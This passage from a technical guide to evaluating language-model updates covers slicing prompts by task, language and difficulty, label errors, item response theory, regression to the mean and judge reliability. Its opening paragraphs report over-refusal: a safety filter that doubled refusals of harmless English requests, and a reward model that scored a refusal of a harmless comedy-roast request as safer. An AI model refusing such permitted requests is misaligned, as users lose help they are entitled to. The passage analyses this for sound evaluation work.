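The filter reduced violations most in English, but it also doubled the number of harmless English requests refused. That may be acceptable, since the refusal rate started very low. Meta's breakdown by hazard shows that violations fell by 100% for defamation, 91% for hate and 60% for privacy, but it gives only one false refusal figure for all hazards combined. A team using that breakdown could not tell whether the extra refusals mostly affected people asking about privacy or about health.

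A safety reward model's score, like a set of harmful prompts, can fail to reveal unnecessary refusals, and it can even reward them. Meta trained versions of Llama 2 with different amounts of safety data and, in one illustrative example, gave each a harmless request for jokes to use at a comedy roast. The version trained with 10% of the safety data supplied a joke, and its answer scored 0.18 for safety and 0.66 for helpfulness. The version trained with 50% refused, and its answer scored 0.94 for safety and 0.41 for helpfulness.

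Even when a safety slice includes both harmful and harmless prompts, averaging their results can hide a regression, so each type should have its own row. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful prompts and refuses 5% of harmless ones, and the new model's rates are 2% and 25%. If half the prompts in the slice are harmful, the share of acceptable answers falls from 92.5% to 86.5%. If nine tenths are harmful, it rises from 90.5% to 95.7%.

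### Labelling and settling disagreements

Li and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 Plus, independently label items from 16 benchmarks. Both models received the same instructions, along with the question, any answer options, the reference answer and, where known, the scoring rule. If the models chose the same label, the researchers accepted it after a light check. If they differed, a human reviewer read the item and both models' labels and reasons, then chose the label.

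This saves a lot of human time, since people read closely only where the models disagree, but it misses prompts that both models mislabel in the same way. If each model mislabelled 10% of prompts independently, both would be wrong on only 1%. But language models learn from much of the same text and tend to mislabel the same prompts, so the real figure could be a lot higher. To check, a person can label a random sample of the prompts on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels. If the person finds no mistakes in 200 such prompts, the true error rate among all the prompts on which the models agreed is probably below 1.5%.

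People disagree as well, and some dimensions cause more trouble than others. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two labellers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two people agree on 90% of prompts in a set where chance alone would produce 80%, kappa is only 0.5.

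Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, had two people label 129 prompt collections on six dimensions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.857 for subject area and between 0.813 and 0.862 for four others, such as who published the collection. It was 0.606 for "cognitive intent", the kind of thinking the prompts call for. The labellers classified entire collections and could consult documentation, whereas someone labelling a single prompt has less information. A team that wants slices for reasoning or creativity should expect more disagreement over labels than with slices for medicine or law, and should test its definitions on a small sample first.

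The same survey tested lightweight methods for automatically sorting prompts into business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing. A classifier using *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, reached an average F1 of 0.74 across the five areas, compared with 0.20 for guessing. That is good enough to find candidate prompts for a slice in a large set of user requests, but it would mislabel far too many prompts to provide the final labels for an evaluation set.

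### How label errors hide a loss

A mislabelled prompt brings its own result into a slice where it doesn't belong. If a share *e* of the prompts in a slice really belong to another group, the reported win rate is

$$\text{reported} = (1-e)\,v + e\,u,$$

where *v* is the win rate on the prompts that belong and *u* the win rate on the strays. In the running example, the true win rate is 42% on coding and 60% on chat. If 20% of the "coding" slice is really chat, the slice reports 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 60 = 45.6%. The loss is 8 points and the table shows 4.4. At about 44% chat, it would show no loss at all.

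Labelling errors most distort small slices that receive misclassified prompts from a large one. In the running example, suppose a labeller is right about 98% of the 700 chat prompts and calls the other 2% factual questions. Those 14 prompts join a factual slice of only 50. More than a fifth of that slice is now chat, and its measured win rate is 44.4% instead of the true 40%. Overall labelling accuracy would still be high, so a useful audit samples prompts from each labelled slice and counts how many belong there.

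Errors in the other direction do less damage if they are random. When a few coding prompts are labelled as chat at random, the coding slice gets smaller but its expected win rate stays the same. These errors are rarely random, though, because a labeller that identifies coding prompts by looking for blocks of code will miss the ones that describe a program in ordinary words. If the new model got worse mainly on those prompts, the losses would be counted in the chat slice, where they would be hard to detect among 700 other prompts.

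A team that knows the share of stray prompts can solve the formula for *v* and recover the 42%. This assumes that the strays behave like typical chat, which is doubtful because prompts near a boundary are the most likely to be mislabelled. Correcting the labels and regrouping the existing judgements is safer and requires no new answers from either model.

### Crossing dimensions and checking coverage

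Separate dimensions make it possible to look at combinations such as coding in Hindi, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight tasks, ten languages and three difficulty levels (covered in the next section) give 21 slices if each dimension is analyzed separately, and 8 × 10 × 3 = 240 cells if all three are crossed. A set of 1,000 prompts would have about four per cell, and even 50 per cell would require 12,000 prompts. Li and colleagues list 11 task types, 4 language values, 5 values for how much context an item needs and 8 forms of answer. Crossing just those fields would produce 1,760 cells, many of them impossible, such as writing a program whose required answer is yes or no.

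Few teams can fill such a grid, so they have to choose which combinations get their own slice. A company whose customers write software in India might split its coding prompts by language but keep creative writing as a single slice. Teams should make this choice before they see the results, because anyone who looks through 240 cells of four prompts each will find some that look alarming by chance.

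Even teams that report only single dimensions should inspect the cross-table, because one dimension can distort the results for another. Suppose a new model wins 60% of chat comparisons and 42% of coding comparisons in every language. If the Hindi prompts are 90% chat and 10% coding, the Hindi win rate is 58.2%. If the English prompts are 60% chat and 40% coding, the English win rate is 52.8%. The model appears to have improved more in Hindi, although its win rate on each task is the same in both languages. Using the same mix of tasks in each language removes this gap. Apple's evaluation left out subjects such as maths and coding outside US English because they depend little on locale. This saves effort, but the results for US English and the other locales then come from different mixes of tasks. The evaluation also can't detect a regression on coding requests written in Korean.

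An evaluation slice can also cover its own category unevenly. A "coding" slice, for example, might consist almost entirely of short Python functions, with hardly any debugging or database queries. Fang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in research on language models. They mapped 15,934 papers to 14 domains, and in 10 of those domains a single skill appeared in at least 90% of the papers. The other skills in those domains got much less attention than the domain totals suggested. For Llama 3, Meta guarded against such imbalance in its evaluation slices by spreading the prompts in each category evenly over its subcategories.

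It also helps to label a sample of real user requests with the same definitions, plus an "other" label. If 15% of real requests end up under "other", the dimensions are missing something people use the model for. Real requests come with privacy obligations, so a team may have to write new prompts modelled on them instead of copying them into the set.

### Freezing the set

Once the labels are settled, the team freezes the prompts, labels and definitions together under one version number, because a later change to any of them changes what a slice measures. For instance, moving election questions out of "specialised advice" would alter that slice's score even if the model stayed the same. If a change is necessary, the team can regroup the old judgements under the new labels and run both models on any added prompts.

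The prompts that are scored also have to stay the same across comparisons. In its Llama 2 evaluation, Meta dropped prompts longer than 1,000 tokens from comparisons with other open models. Meta reported 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn prompts for the comparison with ChatGPT, but 1,917 and 1,293 for the one with MPT, an open model. Single-turn prompts therefore made up 46% of the ChatGPT comparison and 60% of the MPT comparison, so the two overall win rates are based on different mixes of prompts.

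Frozen test prompts also have to be kept secret, because a model trained on them can improve on them without improving at anything else. The teams that built Llama 3 had no access to the prompts for its human evaluation. AILuminate splits its prompts into a practice set of 12,000 and a hidden set of the same size for official tests. MLCommons designed the two sets to have statistically equivalent coverage of the hazards, so developers can use the practice set to find weak categories without seeing the official prompts. If a model later does much better on the practice set than on the hidden set in one hazard category, its developers have probably trained on the practice prompts, and its practice score for that hazard is no longer reliable.

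## Dividing prompts by difficulty

Dividing prompts by difficulty, as well as by task and language, is useful because a model can improve on hard prompts while starting to make mistakes on easy ones. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested six language models on problems ranked by difficulty. On the chess puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo did better at the simpler ones and Claude 3 Opus at the more complex ones, so their overall ranking depends on how many of each the set contains. But difficulty is harder to label than language because it depends on who is answering.

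### Human ratings

People can rate each prompt's difficulty. Meta sorted its Llama 3 human-evaluation prompts into three levels, roughly 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. A mostly hard set helps distinguish strong models that would all do well on easy prompts. It also gives easy prompts only about a tenth of the weight in the overall win rate.

If people have already attempted the problems, their results can be used instead of opinions to rate difficulty. For maths competitions, Ding and colleagues started from the percentage of students who solved each problem. On their scale from 0 to 1, a question about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.13, and one about the integers in a 16 × 16 table has 0.78. Opinions are less dependable for some kinds of question. When they asked volunteers which of two problems was harder, many struggled with science and commonsense questions, but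 not with school maths.

Human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which prompts models fail. *RIDE* (2025) compares human ratings of 2,000 maths questions with the results of 35 models and finds a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. A slice that people consider easy may therefore include prompts that most models fail. Such a slice is still worth having because users are likely to be annoyed when a model fails at something they find simple.

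### Pass rates and item response theory

The alternative is to have a panel of models answer every prompt and label the prompts by pass rate, for example "easy" above 80% and "hard" below 20%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a raw failure rate ignores how capable the failing models were. If half of a group of strong models passed one prompt and half of a group of weak models passed another, the first prompt is harder.

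*Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from human testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the models together. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* solves item *i* is

$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. Roughly speaking, fitting means searching for the abilities and difficulties that best account for all the recorded passes and failures. For multiple-choice questions, Ding and colleagues add a guessing probability *c*:

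$$P(\text{solved}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

With four options, *c* is about 25%, so even a hopeless model passes a quarter of the time.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* applied this to three existing datasets, using results from thousands of models on a public leaderboard, and to the competition maths, using students' results. For its other two datasets, programming contests and chess puzzles, it used Glicko-2, a rating system that treats each attempt as a game between the solver and the problem and allows the solver's skill to change over time. For most of their 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues chose only 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and ran each up to 32 times per item.

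If every model attempts every item equally often, the simple form of item response theory (IRT) ranks items in the same order as plain failure rate, because its difficulty estimate depends only on an item's total number of passes. *RIDE* found that the two measures match human ratings about equally well. IRT helps more when different models attempted different items.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of the formula, which multiplies $\theta_j - b_i$ by a *discrimination* $a_i$ that measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so a team can use this estimate to find faulty questions before it freezes the set.

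The precision of difficulty estimates depends mainly on the number of different models, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and that number is often small. Running the same model more times doesn't help much, because it only improves the estimate of how hard the item is for that model. Sun and colleagues checked their panel by leaving out one model at a time and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates.

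Even with good labels, a larger fall in one difficulty slice doesn't show that the damage is specific to that level. If a model's ability drops by half a unit everywhere, its pass rate goes from 98% to 97% on an easy item, from 50% to 38% on a medium one and from 10% to 6% on a hard one. *CurveShift* (2026) accounts for this by adding a term to the IRT formula for success on hard items beyond what a model's overall ability predicts.

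### Regression to the mean

The old model's results are the most tempting source of difficulty labels because the team already has them. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a true pass rate of 70% under both the old and new models. The team runs the old model once, labels the prompts it passed "easy" and the rest "hard", and then runs the new model.

| Label | Prompts | Old model, labelling run | New model | Old model, second run |
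|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Hard | 300 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| **All prompts** | **1,000** | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |

The new model appears to have lost 30 points on easy prompts and gained 70 on hard ones, although nothing has changed. The old model was lucky on the first 700 prompts and unlucky on the other 300, and its luck did not carry over to the next run. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after noticing that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easy to mistake for a treatment effect without a comparison group. Here, the second run of the old model is the comparison group.

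Real prompts differ in difficulty, so a single run gives some information about which ones are hard. If half the prompts have a true pass rate of 90% and half have 50%, the slice labelled "easy" will score about 76% on the next run and the "hard" slice about 57%. The labels are crude but usable. It is a mistake, however, to use the run that chose the slices as the baseline for measuring change. A team can avoid this by discarding the scores from the labelling run and running the old model again.

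Separate runs remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of the old model's particular strengths. For example, if 100 prompts are equally difficult, but the old model reliably solves only one half and the new model only the other, the old model's results will label the first half "easy" and the second half "hard" however often it runs. The new model then seems to collapse on easy prompts, even though the models differ only in which prompts they solve. Labels from people or from a panel that excludes the two models avoid both problems.

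A similar bias shows up in *Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024), a set of 269 questions about images. Its makers put 100 questions in the hard slice because their own model, Reka Core, had not answered them fully correctly. Core beat the smaller Reka Flash by 62.8% to 59.9% on the normal questions and lost by 38.2% to 39.2% on the hard ones. Padlewski and colleagues acknowledge that Core's hard score is artificially low. A later version of Core would probably score higher on that slice even if it were no better overall.

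### Two model updates, question by question

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a pattern similar to the one in the table above. The study compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark. There were 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics, and each model answered every question ten times. Overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 47.7% for Qwen.

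To see how performance on individual questions had changed, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. It divides the change in a question's pass rate by an estimate of measurement error, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Before grouping the questions by accuracy, Cacioli dropped those at the *floor* (never solved) or *ceiling* (always solved) under both versions. These made up 52.4% of the questions for Llama and 67.4% for Qwen. The rest split as follows:

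| Old model's accuracy | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 454 questions: 163 improved, none got worse | 273 questions: 83% changed, all improved |
| 80–100% | 187 questions: 105 got worse, none improved | 218 questions: 81% changed, mostly for the worse |

The old model's accuracy comes from the same ten runs that serve as the baseline, so some regression to the mean is inevitable. The exclusions add to it. Llama 3 never solved 906 questions and always solved 524, and the study dropped 1,048 of these 1,430. The other 382, or 40% of the questions kept for Llama, stayed in only because the new version's result was different. Because accuracy on these questions started at 0% or 100%, it could move in only one direction. The equivalent share for Qwen is 56%.

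The test for reliable change is also too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. It uses one error estimate for all 2,000 questions, most of which hardly vary from run to run, so a difference of two correct answers in ten is enough to count as a reliable change. If a question has a true pass rate of 50% under both versions, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. Ten independent runs can't measure a 50% pass rate precisely enough to justify that threshold, although Cacioli argues that the single estimate is conservative because estimating the error separately by difficulty flagged even more changes.

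A further check compares the number of changes in each direction with a benchmark obtained by shuffling the version labels. For Llama, 321 questions improved and 270 got worse, both above the benchmark of 229. For Qwen, 306 improved, just above the benchmark of 299, and 254 got worse, below it. These benchmarks are close to what we would expect if each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a loss, so the check seems to test whether improvements and losses are balanced, not whether the changes exceed noise. The Llama comparison also looks inconsistent. A benchmark of 229 fits 426 changed questions, the total behind one of the paper's figures for Llama (44.7% changed), but 321 and 270 add up to 591, the total behind another (62.1%).

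Luck can't explain all of it, because many of the questions that changed reliably really did become easier or harder for the new version. Their median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, and noise almost never produces shifts that large. But two versions with different strengths would produce the same pattern, as with the 100 prompts above, so the pattern doesn't show that updates damage what a model is good at. Cacioli accepts that "regression toward the middle" explains why low scores rose and high scores fell. The study's data would allow a cleaner test, which is to sort the questions by Qwen 2.5's pass rate and then see how each group changed from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

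The results by subject are stronger evidence of regressions. More physics questions got worse than improved for Llama, and more law questions got worse than improved for Qwen. Each model gained on the other three subjects. The subjects were fixed before any model answered, so they can't have been selected for lucky results, and about as many questions should improve by chance as get worse.

### Prompts that can't show a change

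A prompt that both models always solve, or that neither ever solves, can't help to tell them apart. In IRT, the information an item gives about a model's ability is

$$a_i^2\, p\,(1 - p),$$

where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. This is largest at 50% and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. At 99%, an item gives about 4% as much information as an equally discriminating one at 50%.

Such prompts also make changes on other prompts harder to see, because they count toward the average but their scores stay the same. In a head-to-head comparison, two flawless answers to an easy prompt should tie, which has the same effect.

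A team looking for regressions should keep at least some of the prompts that the old model always solves. Scores on those prompts can only fall, and the team would want to know if they did. A "hard" slice made up mostly of prompts that the old model never solves would be almost useless for finding regressions, even if it were good for measuring progress, because the new model can't do worse on them.

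Gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty can also hide changes. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where a benchmark has no items, no amount of repeated testing on that benchmark can reliably detect the improvement. The same reasoning applies if the model gets worse in that range. In 10 of their 25 benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. An even spread is their default only when nobody knows which difficulty levels matter most. A team that knows how hard its users' requests are should match the difficulty of those requests instead.

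### Why difficulty labels expire

Labels based on model results go out of date as models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds that a substantial share of MMLU-Pro's questions are very easy for current models, even though it was designed as a harder successor to MMLU. Hofmann and colleagues simulated this change within a single training run, using 50 checkpoints and the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. The most informative items were very easy at the start of the run and very difficult at the end. Scores on a slice labelled "medium" at the start could therefore reach the ceiling by the time the team chooses a checkpoint.

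Human difficulty labels seem to last longer than labels based on model results. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple classifiers to read a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. As reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, human-labelled difficulty became easier to read and difficulty based on model results became harder. This evidence is indirect and comes from one model, but it fits the explanation that a problem's difficulty for people doesn't change when a model gets better.

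If a team updates the labels by moving every newly solved prompt out of the "hard" slice, the slice's score can stay near 20% even as models improve for years. The team should therefore regroup the old model's results under the new labels, as with any other change to a frozen set. It also helps to record which models the labels are based on and when they were set, since "hard" could otherwise mean hard for a model that nobody uses any more.

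## Scoring every slice by the same standard

However carefully a team sorts its prompts, it can compare the slices only if the judge is about equally good in all of them. Suppose the new model truly wins a share *p* of the comparisons in a slice, and the judge picks the right winner with probability *a*, whichever model that is. Leaving ties aside, the judge's verdicts will on average show a win rate of

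$$ap + (1-a)(1-p).$$

The first term is the real wins that the judge labels correctly, and the second is the losses it labels as wins. A true win rate of 40% is measured as 42% if the judge is right 90% of the time (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60), as 46% if it is right 70% of the time, and as 50% if its labels are random. The distance from 50% is multiplied by 2*a* − 1, so errors of this kind make losses look smaller.

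In the running example, the new model's measured win rate is 42% on coding and 44% on non-English prompts. If the judge is right 90% of the time on coding and 70% of the time on non-English prompts, the true win rates are 40% and 35%, so the loss is larger on non-English prompts even though the measured win rate is lower on coding.

Judge errors can also make a model appear to lose if they mostly go against that model. Suppose two models are equally good in a slice, so each wins half the comparisons, but the judge correctly labels 90% of the old model's wins and only 70% of the new model's. The new model is credited with 70% of its own wins and 10% of the old model's, so its measured win rate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

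*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports similarly lopsided errors by a model judge in legal question answering. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. Of all answers, it rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted only 0.9% that people rejected, so it counted 62.1% as correct, while people counted 72.0%. The judge sometimes rejected accurate answers for lacking detail, so a new model that gave the same facts more briefly could look less accurate.

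*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that judge errors can reverse a result. Two model judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, whose answer key gives the true scores. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. In maths, where the models were practically level, the judges put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling whether Gemma's biology answers were correct than whether Qwen's were. Two checkpoints of one policy usually write more alike than models from different companies, so a judge's errors should differ less between them, unless training has changed the style of the answers.

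### Agreement with people by language

For *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen people who spoke English and at least one South Asian language checked GPT-4o's safety labels on 3,000 answers, balanced across languages, models and kinds of harm. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.63 across the languages, but an average like this can hide a language in which GPT-4o is a much worse judge.

Separate figures for each language are more useful. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a model judge labeled whether answers were refusals, and native speakers reviewed 320 of its labels in each language. They agreed with 95.6% of the labels in Hindi, 93.4% in Bengali and 92.8% in Tamil, but only 79% in Telugu. In every Telugu disagreement, the judge had labeled an answer a refusal and the reviewer had not. Agreement between the judge and a second model judge showed no such drop, so a team that compared only the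 two judges would have missed the problem. But the 320 Telugu labels covered only 16 prompts, and four of those prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements, so the problem may come more from a few awkward prompts than from Telugu as a whole.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges that sorted answers into compliance and refusal typically matched people more than 85% of the time, but did worse and varied more in Igbo, a Nigerian language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 1,238 responses, using four criteria. Agreement, measured by a kappa that gives credit for near misses, was 0.83 on one criterion and about 0.1 on two others. On those two, the human's scores averaged 0.05 and the judge's averaged over 0.5. On the fourth, the judge's average was twice the human's, but the judge ranked the responses in nearly the same order.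 Inflated scores like these do less harm in a comparison of two models, because both models' scores are inflated.

Judges can also be too harsh. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores with those of native speakers of ten African languages on 100 language-tutoring samples. The speakers usually gave higher scores, and the differences were larger in Yoruba and Zulu. A team therefore can't assume that a judge errs in the same direction in every language it handles poorly.

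Many researchers don't check their judge in every language it scores. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared their judge with human judgments or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no human or reference check in any language, and three of those used judges on languages with little training data.

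A cheaper check, which doesn't require speakers of each language, is to give the judge the same content in several languages and see whether its verdicts agree. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this, and the most consistent judge, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of only 0.54. A judge that changes its verdict on identical content must be wrong in at least one language, though this check can't identify which.

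### Agreement with people by task

How well a judge agrees with people can depend as much on what it is judging as on the language. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other on whether an answer met checkable requirements, but 58% as well on whether the language was acceptable and 66% as well on whether the answer contained made-up claims. On those last two questions, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did with each other. Taking a vote among more judges would therefore mostly reinforce the opinions they share.

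*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives the correlation between human ratings and two small judges for five types of task:

| Task | Llama 3 8B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

These models are old and small, and a current large one would probably do better throughout. But the two judges have different weak spots, so replacing one with the other could make a loss in maths appear or disappear even if the policy hasn't changed. Running a judge several times doesn't reveal such weaknesses. Llama gave identical scores on repeated runs more often than Qwen (97.3% of the time versus 92.3%), but agreed less with people overall.

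Agreement between model judges and humans can also vary widely between tasks within a single project. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) checked all its model judges against 400 human annotations. Kappa was 0.88 for marking benchmark answers and roughly 0.5 for grading the quality of a set of categories.

### Choosing a scorer for each slice

When a program can check an answer, it is usually a better judge than a model. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping, programs extracted the model's choice from structured answers, and manual review of 200 answers agreed with the programs on 98.5%. All three errors came from a task that required matching overlapping text. Programs also miss things, so a slice may need a second scorer for whatever the first one can't detect.

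| Slice | Main scorer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Unit tests, which run the code and check its results | Behaviour without a test; unreadable code |
| Maths and short factual questions | Reference answers | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Instructions about length or layout | Format checks | Poor content in the right format |
| Chat and writing in well-supported languages | Model judge checked against people | Qualities that people notice and the judge doesn't |
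| Languages the judge reads poorly | Native speakers | Errors outside the speakers' own expertise |
| Medicine or law without a reference answer | Practitioners in the field | Problems for readers who aren't experts |

A reference answer can reduce the need for experts. For *Beyond Case Law*, two of the paper's own authors rated the legal answers using the official answer and the relevant documents, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.88. It is harder to do without people who speak the language being tested. *M-GATE* (2026) has models translate English into another language and back, then shows judges only the resulting English. The average of three judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.78 over 300 items, with no drop for languages that have less training text. But those judges can't tell whether the translation into the other language would sound natural to a speaker.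 For a coding request in Hindi, a team could test the code with unit tests, have a Hindi speaker rate the explanation, and use a simple script to flag answers in the wrong language.

Using several scorers makes the slices harder to compare. A team can put unit tests on the win-rate scale by counting a win when only the new model's program passes, a loss when only the old one's does, and a tie otherwise. The win rate is then 50% plus half the change in pass rate. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 64%, the win rate is 42%, as in the running example. The pass rates are worth reporting too, because 42% may sound like a mild loss even though the new model writes a fifth fewer working programs.

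### Length and formatting

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested models in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Model judges that compared pairs of answers ranked the systems in the opposite order from native speakers. The paper doesn't establish why, but it warns against relying on such comparisons without controlling for length. Judges that scored one answer at a time ranked the systems more like native speakers did, but gave them scores that were closer together. On grammar, they scored one model 0.76 points above a much weaker one, compared with a gap of 1.78 points in native speakers' scores.

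A judge's preference for longer answers can completely hide a loss in a slice where the judge has trouble assessing quality. Suppose the new model's true win rate is 40% in both English and Hindi, and its answers are longer on 80% of prompts, regardless of quality. In English, the judge picks the longer answer without weighing quality in 10% of comparisons and is right in the rest, so the measured win rate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44%. If the judge picks by length in 40% of Hindi comparisons, the measured win rate there is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56%, and the loss looks like a gain. If the new model's answers were usually shorter, the same preference would exaggerate the loss.

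What people want also varies by slice. Headings and bullet points help in a comparison of phones but would spoil a letter of condolence, and extra explanation around code may help a beginner but annoy an expert. A single length correction fitted to the whole set would mostly reflect chat, which supplies 70% of the prompts in the running example. It is safer to split each slice by whether the new answer was longer or shorter, then compare the win rates from the judge and from people in each part. If the judge favours long answers more than people do in Hindi but not in English, the Hindi slice needs more human verdicts.

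### Checking a judge with human labels

To check a judge, a team draws a random sample of comparisons from each slice. People who know the language or subject judge them without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote which answer. Having two people judge some of the same pairs shows how much agreement to realistically expect. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to correct a judge group by group, and warns that it may not protect groups missing from the human-labelled data. That is a good reason to label some comparisons in even the smallest slices.

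Very small samples can't reliably show whether two slices differ. *Script Gap* (2025) checked a judge on 20 medical messages per language, all typed in Latin letters, and found agreement on 19 in Hindi (95%) and 15 in Nepali (75%), a gap that chance could easily produce. Kappa is essential here too, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) argues. In *Script Gap*, for example, Hindi had higher raw agreement than Marathi (95% against 90%) but a lower kappa (0.64 against 0.79).

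If a judge matches people on 45 of 50 comparisons, its true accuracy is probably between 79% and 96%. A measured win rate of 42% would then correspond to a true win rate between 36% and 41%, before allowing for the limited number of prompts in the slice. This range assumes that the judge's errors don't favour either model, which the team can check by comparing the judge's win rate with people's on the same sample. Suppose the judge reports 44% for all the non-English prompts, but on a sample of 40 of them it reports 45% and people report 35%. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives an estimate of 34% for the slice. This is a simple form of *prediction-powered inference*, one of several corrections that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews.

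The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates how often the judge is right about good answers and about bad ones, then solves for the true score. Fiedler warns that reusing these two rates for other models, which would save labelling, is justified only if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Sharing the rates between Gemma and Qwen made both judges' errors worse. One judge's estimate of how far Gemma trailed Qwen grew from 4.6 to 8.9 points in maths and from 12.7 to 33.0 points in biology. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but greatly overstated its lead.

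Correcting a model judge also takes many human labels. In one example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, getting the uncertainty range below 10 points takes about 200 labels, even with unlimited test prompts. The three smaller slices in the running example have only 300 prompts between them, so people could judge them all and leave the chat slice to the model judge. Correction makes more sense when a slice has far more prompts than people can read.

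### Strict and loose scoring

Even when a program does the scoring, whether a slice got worse can depend on which of the program's scores is used. Among other model upgrades, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested the move from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. One test was IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Each model answered every prompt 50 times. The official checker gives a strict result for the answer as written and a loose result after cleaning up certain surface formatting. For instance, an answer that must begin with a particular word could fail the strict check because the model put asterisks around the word, but pass the loose check, which removes them.

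Under strict scoring, Sol scored 60.7%, 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's 64.6%. Under loose scoring, both models scored just under 70%, with Sol 0.04 points lower. The gap under strict scoring came almost entirely from format failures. Out of 15,000 answers, Sol had 585 fewer correct than GPT-5.5, 581 more format failures, and only 6 more that were wrong for other reasons.

Both results are correct, and which one to use depends on what happens to the answer. If a program reads it and expects an exact format, the strict result matters, because an answer the program can't read is as useless as a wrong one. If a person reads it in a chat window, the loose result is closer to their experience, because they may not notice stray formatting. If a developer can add a clean-up step before the program reads the answer, the importance of the 3.9-point loss depends mostly on how much work that step takes.

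A team has to apply the same reading to both models, whichever one it chooses. Scoring GPT-5.5 loosely and Sol strictly would show a loss of about 9 points, and doing the reverse would show a gain of about 5.

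## How many prompts each slice needs

Even with a perfect judge, the 40% win rate on factual questions in the running example could be due to chance. It comes from only 50 prompts, and on 50 other factual prompts the new model might have won half the comparisons. Before running either model, a team can work out how much the win rate tends to vary by chance, and so how many prompts it needs.

### The standard error of a win rate

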